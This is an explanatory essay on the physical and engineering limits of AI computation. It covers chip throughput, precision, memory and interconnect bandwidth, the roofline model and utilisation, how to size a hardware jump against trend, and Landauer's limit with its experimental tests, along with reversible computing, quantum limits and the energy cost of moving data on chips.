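# Physical limits of computation, and whether interconnect or other hardware bottlenecks could suddenly speed up AI

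## What decides how much useful work a set of chips can do?

The laws of physics limit how much computation a machine can do with a given amount of matter, energy and time. Present computers operate far below those limits. Their practical limits come from engineering and supply, such as how much energy a transistor uses to switch, how fast data moves between memory and processor, and how many chips factories produce. These limits matter for AI because its progress has relied so heavily on computation. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

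If one part of a computing system limits the rest, improving that part might make much more computation available at once, and AI systems might then improve faster than the trend suggests. Interconnect, the links that carry data between chips, is a common candidate. Others are memory, electric power, and the supply of chips and training data. Judging any of them requires a few units of measurement and one simple rule about bottlenecks.

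### Operations, energy and precision

Today's AI models consist largely of tables of numbers called weights. Running a model means multiplying other numbers by those weights and adding up the results. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" is a format that stores a number as a few digits and an exponent, like scientific notation). FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP/s (operations per second) measures the speed of a chip. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

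Energy efficiency is measured in operations per joule (FLOP/J). A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's FLOP/J is its FLOP/s divided by its power in watts. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, rates its Blackwell Ultra at 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers and at up to 1,400 watts. That comes to about 3.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

That figure is for 8-bit numbers, and a FLOP/J figure means almost nothing without its precision, which is the number of bits a machine uses for each number. Fewer bits mean smaller circuits and less data to move. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a rough rule that halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput. Blackwell Ultra does 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, twice that at 8 bits and six times that at 4 bits, so the same chip's efficiency ranges from 1.8 × 10^12 to 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/J.

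Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values. NVIDIA's 4-bit format compensates by giving each block of sixteen numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which raises storage to 4.5 bits per number, and by adding another scale factor for the whole table. By NVIDIA's own account, accuracy is often within about 1% of that of 8-bit arithmetic, though this claim is more about running models than training them. Number formats can't shrink many more times, because they have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI judges that developers had taken most of the easy gains by 2025.

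Many published peak rates are "sparse" figures, which a chip reaches only when a fixed share of the weights are zero and the hardware skips them. NVIDIA lists a sparse rate of 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits for a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, and the ordinary ("dense") rate is half that. All other rates given here are dense.

### The path of the data

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, they have to reach the circuits that do the multiplying. The nearest memory is on the chip itself. Blackwell Ultra has 160 processing blocks, each with 256 kilobytes for intermediate results, or about 40 megabytes in all. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, holds 288 gigabytes, roughly seven thousand times as much. A large model may not fit in one chip's HBM, so operators spread it over many chips, and data then has to cross the interconnect between them. NVIDIA's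 NVLink connects the 72 chips in a rack, and an ordinary data-centre network connects the racks.

Each step outward offers more room but less bandwidth, the amount of data a memory or link moves per second. The last column below divides the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the bandwidth, which gives the number of operations the chip must do with each arriving byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

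| Route, for one Blackwell Ultra chip | Bandwidth | FLOP per byte needed at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| HBM to processor | 8 TB/s | 625 |
| NVLink to chips in the same rack, each way | 0.9 TB/s | about 5,600 |
| Network to other racks | 0.1 TB/s | 50,000 |

Communication time also depends on latency, the delay before even the smallest message arrives. Sending a message takes roughly the latency plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth. If a network link has a latency of 2 microseconds and the table's bandwidth of 0.1 TB/s, a megabyte takes 12 microseconds, 10 of them for the data to pass through. Doubling the bandwidth cuts the total to 7. A kilobyte takes 2.01 microseconds, so doubling the bandwidth saves almost no time. Engineers can usually increase bandwidth by laying more links side by side. Latency is harder to reduce because part of it comes from distance, and light in glass fibre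 takes about half a microsecond to travel 100 metres.

### The roofline rule

Processors can fetch data for the next piece of work while they calculate the present one. If the overlap is perfect, the time for a job is simply the longer of two times, the time for the arithmetic and the time for moving the data. Berkeley Lab teaches the same idea as a rule about speed:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × FLOP per byte moved)

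Engineers call this the roofline because its graph slopes upward as the number of operations per byte increases, then flattens at the chip's peak speed. Where a job falls on the graph depends on how often it reuses each byte it fetches.

Matrix multiplication, which is most of what an AI model does, can be limited by either memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, which fill 100 megabytes of HBM at 8 bits each. Pushing a single token (a word or piece of a word) through this layer takes 200 million FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per weight. At peak speed, Blackwell Ultra would finish the arithmetic in 0.04 microseconds, but fetching the weights takes 12.5 microseconds. The chip does only 2 FLOP for each byte it fetches, so at 8 × 10^12 bytes per second it can reach at most 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about a third of one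 per cent of its peak.

Processing 10,000 tokens together increases the arithmetic to 2 × 10^12 FLOP, which takes 400 microseconds. The data to move, counting weights, inputs and outputs, grows only to 300 megabytes, which takes 37.5 microseconds. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for all 10,000 tokens, so the arithmetic circuits never run short of data. The whole batch takes only 32 times as long as a single token.

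*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, which engineers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, gives the general formula. Processing a batch of B tokens through a layer with D inputs and F outputs takes 2BDF operations and, at 16 bits, moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes to and from memory. When B is much smaller than D and F, this is almost exactly B operations per byte, so a chip reaches its peak arithmetic speed once the batch size exceeds the ratio of that speed to its memory bandwidth. This threshold is about 300 tokens for NVIDIA's older H100 and, by the same calculation, about 310 for Blackwell Ultra. Going from 16 to 8 bits hardly changes it, because the arithmetic speeds up by the same factor as the data shrinks.

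The same rule applies to links between chips. Suppose two chips split a 16-bit multiplication by each taking half of the inputs, then swap and add their partial sums. By the textbook's algebra, the break-even point depends on the number of inputs, D, but not on the batch size. With Blackwell Ultra's figures, D must exceed about 5,600 over NVLink and 50,000 over the network between racks. Large models have layers upwards of 8,000 wide, so this split works well inside a rack and badly between racks.

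The roofline limits the sudden gains that any single improvement can bring. Doubling the memory bandwidth would halve the time for the one-token job, but even infinite bandwidth would not speed up the job with 10,000 tokens. According to NVIDIA's published figures, its newest chip, Rubin, has 3.5 times Blackwell Ultra's arithmetic speed at 8 bits, 1.6 times at 16 bits, and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, so its speedup depends on the job. Gains are also uneven across whole fleets of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

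The roofline is an upper bound on speed, and real jobs fall short of it. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* points out that programs often read the same input several times, which lowers the true number of operations per byte. Latency can also slow a job. The guide gives the example of a single thread that does 16,000 operations on 16 bytes. At 1,000 FLOP per byte it should run at full speed, but it leaves nearly all of the chip idle, because a GPU hides its internal delays by switching between thousands of threads. If fetching and arithmetic do not overlap at all, a job takes the sum of the two times, which is at most double the roofline's estimate.

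### Training, inference and utilisation

Training sets a model's weights. The chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions were, adjust every weight slightly and repeat. Batches are large enough that memory bandwidth is seldom the main concern. In one of the textbook's examples, 128 chips share about two million tokens per step, or some 16,000 each, far more than the 300 or so a chip needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. Traffic between chips is a bigger concern because they have to combine their adjustments at every step. How much data they must send depends on how engineers divide the run among them.

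Inference is the use of a finished model. The model produces text one token at a time, and the chips must read the weights again for each new token, which is wasteful when they serve only one user, as described above. Operators therefore batch many users together so they share each read of the weights. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the economics can be a thousand times worse without batching. The gains from batching are limited because the chips must also read a stored record of each user's conversation, which users cannot share.

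Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that goes into useful model arithmetic. According to the textbook, H100s and the later B200s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their claimed peak, even in favourable conditions. Whole training runs commonly reach between a third and a half, because of communication, failures and uneven loads. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 Blackwell Ultra chips working at 8 bits would need about 29 days for a job the size of Grok 4's training, compared with under 12 days at 100%. Across 22 models with usable estimates, Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by a factor of only 1.1 a year, with a range that includes no rise.

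Utilisation also limits the speedup possible from better links, memory and software. If a run gets 40% of peak, perfecting all three could make it at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chips at the same precision. Any further speedup needs more arithmetic capacity, from better chips or more of them.

### Three kinds of limit

Arguments about how far hardware can go often mix up limits of quite different sorts.

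Physical limits apply to every possible machine. The best known is Landauer's limit, the minimum heat a computer releases when it erases one bit, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. No design can get below this minimum, though some may avoid erasing bits.

A technology limit applies only to one way of building things. Nearly all present digital chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, which will stop improving well short of what physics permits. A different technology could pass that point, but it would first have to exist at scale.

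Supply limits restrict what people can build and power this year. They depend on factories, memory makers, construction crews and grid connections, and they loosen with money and time. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Supply problems can also lower a chip's specifications, as happened on a small scale with the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's Rubin. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported that NVIDIA was aiming for 22 TB/s, that memory suppliers were struggling to reach it, and that the first chips would probably ship closer to 20 TB/s. NVIDIA now lists Rubin's bandwidth as 19.2 TB/s.

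The huge gap between present chips and the physical limits shows that improvement is possible, but it is almost no help in predicting when it will happen. The more useful gaps for forecasting a sudden change are smaller ones, either between what existing chips could do and what they do now, or between the chips that have been designed and the chips that factories can make.

### What counts as a jump

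AI hardware improves quickly in any ordinary year, so a large gain is not automatically news. A jump, as the word is used here, is a gain well above trend within about a year. Its size is the amount of ordinary progress it is worth:

years of trend = ln(gain) / ln(annual growth factor)

With training computation growing fivefold a year, the 2.5-fold gain from perfect utilisation equals about seven months of growth (ln 2.5 / ln 5 ≈ 0.57 years). Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is four to six times a year, which changes the result by only about a month either way.

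| One-off gain | Months of trend at 4× a year | At 5× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 2× | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 2.5× | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| 10× | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| 100× | 40 | 34 | 31 |

Logarithms are unkind to big numbers: a hundredfold gain, which would be extraordinary, is worth just under three years.

A hardware gain is a jump only if it comes on top of the existing trend. Rubin's 3.5-fold advantage at 8 bits does not qualify, because the fivefold yearly growth in training computation already includes the regular arrival of new chip generations. How many years of progress a gain represents also depends on the trend it is compared with. Energy efficiency grows much more slowly than training computation, by 30 to 40% a year on Epoch AI's figures (it gives both a 40% rate and a doubling time of 2.7 years, which do not quite agree). A 2.5-fold gain in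 FLOP/J would therefore equal about three years' progress in efficiency but only seven months' progress in training computation, even if it all went into training.

The fivefold yearly rate could also fall. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth to longer training runs, and expects runs to reach their longest sensible duration, around nine months, by about 2027. If runs stop lengthening and nothing replaces that contribution, growth would fall to about 3.6 times a year, and the same 2.5-fold gain would equal nearly nine months of growth.

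## What does physics forbid a computer to do?

Physical law sets a minimum on the heat a computer gives off and a maximum on how fast it can switch and how much it can store. The heat limit comes closest to constraining real machines. It applies only when a machine erases information, but ordinary computers do that at almost every step.

### The heat from an erased bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the limit in 1961. Take a memory that holds one bit and is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1. Entropy measures how many states a system might be in. For W equally likely states it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, so the memory's entropy is k ln 2. Now reset the memory to 0, whatever it held before. Only one state remains, and the entropy falls to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall on average,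 so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. They gain it by absorbing heat, and the heat equals the entropy gained multiplied by the temperature T:

heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), the minimum energy to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. A colder machine has a lower limit, but a refrigerator must pump its heat up to room temperature, and even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy to cancel the saving.

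Computers erase information when they perform logic as well as when they clear memory. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and a circuit that keeps only the output has lost the information about which they were. OR, XOR and NAND gates also lose information about their inputs, so ordinary logic must dissipate some energy as heat at every step.

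### Testing the limit

Nobody could measure so little heat directly, and the limit went untested for fifty years. Physicists eventually found they could calculate the heat from a particle's path if they knew the forces acting on it.

The first test, in 2012, used a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015, *Information and thermodynamics*). A laser switching rapidly between two spots made two traps, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier between the traps. They then moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead towards the 0 trap, and raised the barrier again. They ran each version of the procedure a few hundred times. Slower pushes gave off less heat, and a curve fitted to the results levelled off at 0.72 kT, where theory gives 0.69 kT. One weakness is that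 the experimenters averaged over only the successful runs, because the bead ended in the wrong trap at least one time in twenty. Another is that they relied on simulations for the heat from moving the barrier.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided these problems with a trap that existed only in software. A camera located a 200-nanometre particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer applied a voltage to reproduce the forces of two imaginary wells. A barrier 13 kT high between the wells stopped accidental hops. Erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work when extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles. In a control run, the team lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to either side. The particle ended in a random well, so the run erased nothing, and the work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This control is the most convincing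 part of the experiment because it links the work of erasure to the loss of a possible state, not to the handling of the particle.

Other groups have since run erasure experiments with nanomagnets, superconducting circuits and single atoms. Some report erasures below the limit, but none of these overturns it. Individual runs often fall below kT ln 2 because of random thermal fluctuations, but the limit applies to the average. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes a memory with two unequal wells that takes less than kT ln 2 to erase. Its two states have different entropies to begin with, so the simple derivation doesn't apply. In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026), physicists got more than 20% below the limit with a feedback loop that measured the memory and adjusted the forces on it. They count the saving as work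 done by the feedback loop.

A few physicists and philosophers still dispute Landauer's principle. Michael Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, replies that it follows rigorously from the statistical definition of entropy, so the experimental results are unsurprising. The experiments and the theory agree well enough that the limit is safe to use in calculations.

### The price of speed and reliability

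All these measurements approach kT ln 2 only when the erasure is slow. Dragging a particle through a fluid takes a force proportional to its speed. Halving the time doubles the force over the same distance, so the energy lost to friction doubles as well. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, proved that the least possible work, W, for a memory of this kind satisfies

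ln 2 + V/(2Dt) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2V/(Dt)

Here t is the time allowed, V is the variance of the particle's position, which grows with the square of the distance between the wells, and D measures how freely the particle diffuses. According to Jun and colleagues' fit, erasing a bit in 15 seconds took about 2.1 kT of work, three times the minimum. Proesmans and colleagues calculate that the early experiments used two to six times as much extra work as they would have needed with better control.

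A stiffer, less heavily damped memory can be far quicker. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a tiny springboard that vibrates about 1,090 times a second. Their group had already come within 1% of the limit in slow runs. According to their fit, an erasure lasting ten vibrations, or nine milliseconds, takes about 1.1 kT of work. Below about two milliseconds, the springboard warms up because heat can't leave it fast enough. As erasures get shorter still, the standard procedure soon leaves it in the wrong state more than one time in ten. The team used machine learning to find a procedure that cut the work of a one-vibration erasure to a quarter of the standard amount and kept failures to 1% or less.

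Reliability has a price of its own. If an erasure succeeds with probability p, the minimum becomes

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is 0.19 kT for 80% success, 0.64 kT for 99% and 0.69 kT for certain success. Going from 80% to 99% more than triples the minimum, but going from 99% to certain success adds less than a tenth. Keeping the bit afterwards is harder, because random thermal motion can carry a memory over its energy barrier. The chance of this falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so a reliable memory needs a barrier of many kT. In Barros and colleagues' idealised formula, the extra work needed to erase a bit at a given speed is proportional to the barrier's height, so raising the barrier to make a memory more reliable also increases the work needed to erase it quickly.

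Real chips do not follow these curves closely. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements of working memory cells that gave off more heat the longer the operation took. The likely reason is leakage, since such a cell draws current for as long as it has power. Quantum physics does not rule out erasure at speeds close to today's. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022) suggest in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling* that the shortest possible erasure takes about ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. At room temperature that is 2.5 × 10^-14 seconds, about 1/8,000 of one tick of a 5 GHz clock.

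### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit covers only operations that lose information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can avoid them altogether.

Reversible computers are built from gates whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and no information is lost. Toffoli gates alone can carry out any computation, but they leave behind more and more intermediate results, and erasing these would use the energy that the gates had saved. Bennett's solution was to run the computation forwards, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the computation backwards, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value without erasing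 any of them.

The most direct objection is that the machine eventually runs out of blank memory and must erase its old answers. Jun and colleagues call this erasure the only step in computing that must give off heat. For AI, that heat would be tiny, because choosing one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 produces an answer of about 17 bits, while a model with 100 billion weights does some 200 billion operations to choose it.

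Errors are a more persistent source of energy loss. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, points out that a machine has to detect its errors and expel them, which uses kT ln 2 of energy for each bit of error. Friction also remains, so a reversible machine saves energy only if it runs slowly enough.

In his 2014 review *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, Igor Markov objects that quantum mechanics rules out computing with no energy, because faster changes of state need more energy. That is true, but the energy need not become heat. Lloyd describes how a gate can draw energy from a store such as a battery and return it after the operation. Markov's practical objections are stronger. He notes that wires and the amplifiers along them use 30 to 60% of a conventional chip's energy, which reversible logic would not reduce because carrying a bit along a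 wire already erases nothing. He also reports that superconducting circuits had dissipated less than kT ln 2 per operation but had failed to scale up. Bennett's result removes a barrier in principle, but whether anyone can build a useful machine based on it depends on engineering.

### From erasures to FLOP per joule

Comparing an AI chip with Landauer's limit requires an estimate of how many bits the chip erases per operation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation calls a rough note, estimates about ten. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it loses 8 bits, and Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, the limit is 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^13 FLOP/J that the note assumes for current chips. Blackwell Ultra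 reaches 10^13 only with 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers it reaches 3.6 × 10^12, which widens the gap to about seven orders of magnitude.

The allowance for intermediate steps is much too small for a multiplier made of ordinary gates. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers by the schoolbook method means multiplying every bit of one by every bit of the other, which takes 64 AND gates. Adding up the rows takes 48 full adders, which add three bits each, and 8 half adders, which add two. A full adder has five simple gates and a half adder has two, so the multiplier has 320 gates. AI chips then add the product to a running total, which takes a 32-bit adder with another 160 gates. The two operations together take 480 gates, or 240 gates per FLOP.

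Each gate's output is a bit that the next calculation overwrites, so a FLOP erases up to 240 bits. If each adder were a single device with only two outputs, the count would drop to 120. Real 8-bit floating-point circuits multiply fewer digits, but they need extra gates to handle the exponents and line up the sums, so their total is probably similar. Forethought's ceiling is then too high by a factor of 12 to 24 for this kind of circuit.

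Still, Forethought's figure isn't impossible. All those intermediate bits follow from the inputs, so together they contain no more information than the inputs. The waste comes from each gate overwriting its own output without using the bits in the other gates. Frank argues that Landauer's principle is really about this kind of loss, in which a machine discards bits that could have been computed from others. He writes that a machine could in principle take a whole logic network from its old state to its new one in a single step, with no loss for each gate. He adds that conventional transistors could do this too, but very slowly.

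The same reasoning applies to whole layers of a model. The layer described earlier has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, and processes 10,000 tokens in 2 × 10^12 FLOP. If a machine did this computation reversibly and erased only the layer's inputs, it would erase 8 × 10^8 bits, or 0.0004 bits per FLOP.

| What the machine erases | Bits per FLOP | Ceiling in FLOP/J at 300 K | Orders of magnitude above Blackwell Ultra at 8 bits |
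|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs to a whole layer | 0.0004 | 9 × 10^23 | 11.4 |
| About one number per operation (Forethought's assumption) | 10 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 7.0 |
| Every output of every adder and AND gate | 120 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 5.9 |
| Every gate's output | 240 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 5.6 |

The ceiling that Landauer's limit sets on FLOP/J therefore depends on the design, and the ceilings in the table span almost six orders of magnitude.

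Every row also assumes that erasure takes the minimum energy, kT ln 2. At 240 gates per FLOP, Blackwell Ultra's 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s comes to about 10^18 gate operations per second, or nearly 4 × 10^25 a year. If thermal motion upsets each operation with a probability of e^(−barrier/kT), limiting errors to about one a year requires a barrier of 59 kT. The laboratory experiments lowered and raised their barriers gently, but an ordinary circuit would dissipate the full barrier energy at each switch, which is 85 times Landauer's minimum. That would lower the last row's ceiling to about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/J, some 5,000 times Blackwell Ultra's efficiency. Error correction could relax this somewhat. Forethought cites an even lower Epoch AI estimate for CMOS, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

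### The limits on speed and storage

Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. *Computational capacity of the universe* specifies that E is the energy above the system's lowest possible level. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, which is 6 × 10^33 for each joule of energy in the machine. Dividing the energy among more gates slows each gate but doesn't change the total rate. At this limit, Blackwell Ultra's 10^18 gate operations per second would need only about 2 × 10^-16 joules in its circuits.

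Lloyd asked what a one-kilogram computer in a one-litre box could do if all its mass were converted to energy for computing, according to E = mc². The table lists his results and two other limits for the same mass. In the formulas, c is the speed of light, h is Planck's constant (2πħ) and R is the radius of a sphere enclosing the computer.

| Limit | Formula | Value for one kilogram |
|---|---|---|
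| Bremermann's limit on speed | mc²/h | 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second |
| Margolus–Levitin limit on speed, as Lloyd applies it | 2mc²/πħ | 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second |
| Bekenstein's limit on storage | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10^42 bits in a one-litre sphere |
| Lloyd's estimate of storage | entropy/(k ln 2) | 2.1 × 10^31 bits in one litre |

Hans Bremermann's limit is the older of the two speed limits, and Lloyd notes that critics faulted its reading of the uncertainty principle. Jacob Bekenstein's storage limit comes from the physics of black holes, and only a black hole reaches it. A one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of about 10^-27 metres and hold just 4 × 10^16 bits. For a one-litre computer, Lloyd's storage figure is lower than Bekenstein's because he calculates the entropy of a kilogram's worth of radiation filling that volume.

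That radiation would have a temperature of 590 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one in 10^10 operations produced an error, correcting the errors would require the computer to take in and expel 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the sun. Lloyd also considers a less extreme machine, which stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter and could perform about 10^40 operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* also accounts for gravity and gives a limit of 10^39 operations per second for such a computer working serially.

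A computer performing 10^40 gate operations per second could do the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in about a hundredth of a nanosecond. No planned AI hardware comes near a limit of this kind. Markov judges such limits "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers".

### Heat and distance

The speed of light and the need to remove heat constrain today's computers. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, which for Blackwell Ultra amounts to 1,400 watts. A chip's speed therefore cannot exceed its FLOP/J multiplied by the watts its cooling can remove. Markov recounts that Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because its concentrated heat would have required awkward cooling. Chip makers turned to putting several slower processors on one chip.

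No signal can travel faster than light, so distance sets a minimum delay. Light travels 6 centimetres in one tick of a 5 GHz clock, which is close to the size of a chip, and signals in on-chip wires are slower. A signal takes half a microsecond to cross 100 metres of glass fibre, and in that time a single Blackwell Ultra GPU can do 2.5 billion operations.

The speed of light also limits how much parallel hardware can help. Markov takes the argument from a 1988 paper by David Fisher. In t steps, a signal can reach only the processors within a distance proportional to t. In three dimensions, the number of those processors grows as t³, and each has time for at most t steps, so they can contribute at most about t⁴ steps to one result. A job that takes T steps on a single processor therefore needs at least on the order of T^(1/4) steps, however many processors share it. On a flat surface, the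 minimum is on the order of T^(1/3). Markov considers this limit reasonably tight, though he dismisses most fundamental limits as loose.

By this formula, moving from flat chips to solid blocks of circuitry would cut a million-step job to about 30,000 steps, ignoring constant factors. That gain requires an unlimited number of layers, and a stack of two or three would gain far less. Tall stacks are also harder to cool. Doubling the side of a solid cube of circuits gives eight times as many circuits but only four times the surface, so each square centimetre has to shed twice the heat. Spreading the circuits out makes them easier to cool, but signals then have to travel farther.

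## Must moving a bit cost energy?

Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy of kT ln 2 for erasing a bit, but no minimum for moving one. A hard drive coasting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, as the writer DaemonicSigil points out in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Chips, however, send signals by changing the voltage on metal wires, and moving one bit one millimetre this way takes roughly ten million times kT ln 2.

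### Charging a wire

A wire on a chip is separated from nearby wires by a thin insulator, so it acts as a capacitor. Raising its voltage from zero to V takes a charge of CV, where C is its capacitance. The power supply delivers all of that charge at the full voltage V, so it provides CV² of energy. Only half of this is stored on the wire, because the wire's own voltage averages V/2 while it charges. The other half turns into heat in the wire and the transistor feeding it. When the wire later drops back to zero, the stored half turns into heat too. Lowering the resistance doesn't reduce these losses, since it only makes the charge flow faster.

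Each change of voltage therefore uses ½CV² of energy. Capacitance is proportional to length, and the University of Cambridge's *Typical Numerical Values* gives 0.3 femtofarads per micrometre in a worked example. A millimetre of such wire has a capacitance of 300 femtofarads, so each change at 1 volt uses 150 femtojoules (fJ, 10^-15 joules). Random data changes the wire's voltage only every second bit on average, so the average energy is 75 fJ per bit. Modern chips use somewhat less energy because they have lower voltages and better insulators. *On the Model of Computation* (Dally and Vishkin, 2022) gives a figure that works out at 30 fJ per bit per millimetre.

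At its rated 8-bit efficiency, Blackwell Ultra uses about 280 fJ per operation in total. At 30 fJ per bit per millimetre, that much energy would move one 8-bit number just over a millimetre.

### Near memory and far memory

Horowitz (2014), in *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, listed energy figures that chip designers still quote. As MIT's Vivienne Sze reproduces them, multiplying two 32-bit numbers took 3.7 picojoules (pJ, 10^-12 joules). Reading one of those numbers from a small on-chip memory took 5 pJ, and reading it from DRAM, the separate chips that serve as main memory, took 640 pJ. Fetching both numbers from DRAM therefore used about 350 times as much energy as multiplying them.

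Those figures describe 45-nanometre chips. Since then, the energy needed for arithmetic has fallen, but the energy needed to access ordinary DRAM has hardly changed. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives 1.31 pJ for a 32-bit operation on a 7-nanometre chip and still about 20 pJ for each bit from DRAM. HBM uses less energy per bit because it is right beside the processor. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a new chip for running AI models, cites 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3e, the generation that Blackwell Ultra uses. The table below combines this figure with Dally and Vishkin's figures for on-chip memory and wires, and with an estimate for arithmetic from Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023).

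| Step, for one 16-bit number | Energy in pJ | Compared with one operation |
|---|---|---|
| One floating-point operation | 0.15 | 1 |
| Read from an 8-kilobyte memory on the chip | 0.16 | 1 |
| Move 1 millimetre | 0.5 | 3 |
| Read from a 256-megabyte memory on the chip | 15 | 100 |
| Read from HBM3e | 55 | 370 |

The rows come from different chips, so the ratios are rough. The HBM row is also less certain than it looks, because few people have published power measurements of real HBM chips, according to *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

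Storage accounts for little of this energy. In the 256-megabyte memory, communication takes 57.4 of every 58 pJ. In *RPU*'s model of HBM, activating the memory cells takes 0.18 pJ per bit, about a twentieth of the HBM3e total. Most of the rest goes to moving data across each memory chip, down through the stack and over to the processor.

Reusing data saves energy for the same reason that it saves time. In the earlier example of a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, fetching the 100 megabytes of weights from HBM uses about 2.8 millijoules, while the operations for one token use less than 0.06. With 10,000 tokens, fetching data uses about 8 millijoules and the operations use about 560.

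At its full 8 TB/s, Blackwell Ultra's HBM traffic would draw about 220 of the chip's 1,400 watts, so even memory access that used no energy would cut the chip's power by less than a sixth. Cerebras builds a processor from a whole silicon wafer, which keeps much more data on one piece of silicon. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this processor spends far less energy on communication than NVIDIA's H100. Based on rated power and peak speed, though, it still needs 54% of the power of H100s with the same FLOP/s.

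### Cannell's case for a floor

Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that ordinary wires can hardly get any more energy-efficient. His argument starts from the energy barrier that protects a bit from thermal noise, which he puts at about 0.1 electronvolts (eV) for an unreliable bit and 1 eV for a reliable one. An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, or about 56 times Landauer's minimum.

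His second premise is that a wire consists of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at this energy, and that each tile uses up the bit's energy again when it passes the bit on. One eV per nanometre is 160 fJ per millimetre, which he rounds to 100. With weaker signals and complex error correction, he gets about 10 fJ per millimetre.

Third, he notes that this range fits real wires very well, and infers that engineers have little left to gain. He grants that light and superconducting wires are not subject to the floor. But he argues that light's wavelength is too long for it to replace the short wires inside a chip, and that superconductors are even less practical.

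He then applies the floor to the brain. His figures imply about a billion metres of nerve fibre carrying 10 bits per second, which would need at least 1 watt for reliable signals. Computation in the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, would need another 0.1 to 1 watt. Since he puts the brain's power budget at 10 watts, he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

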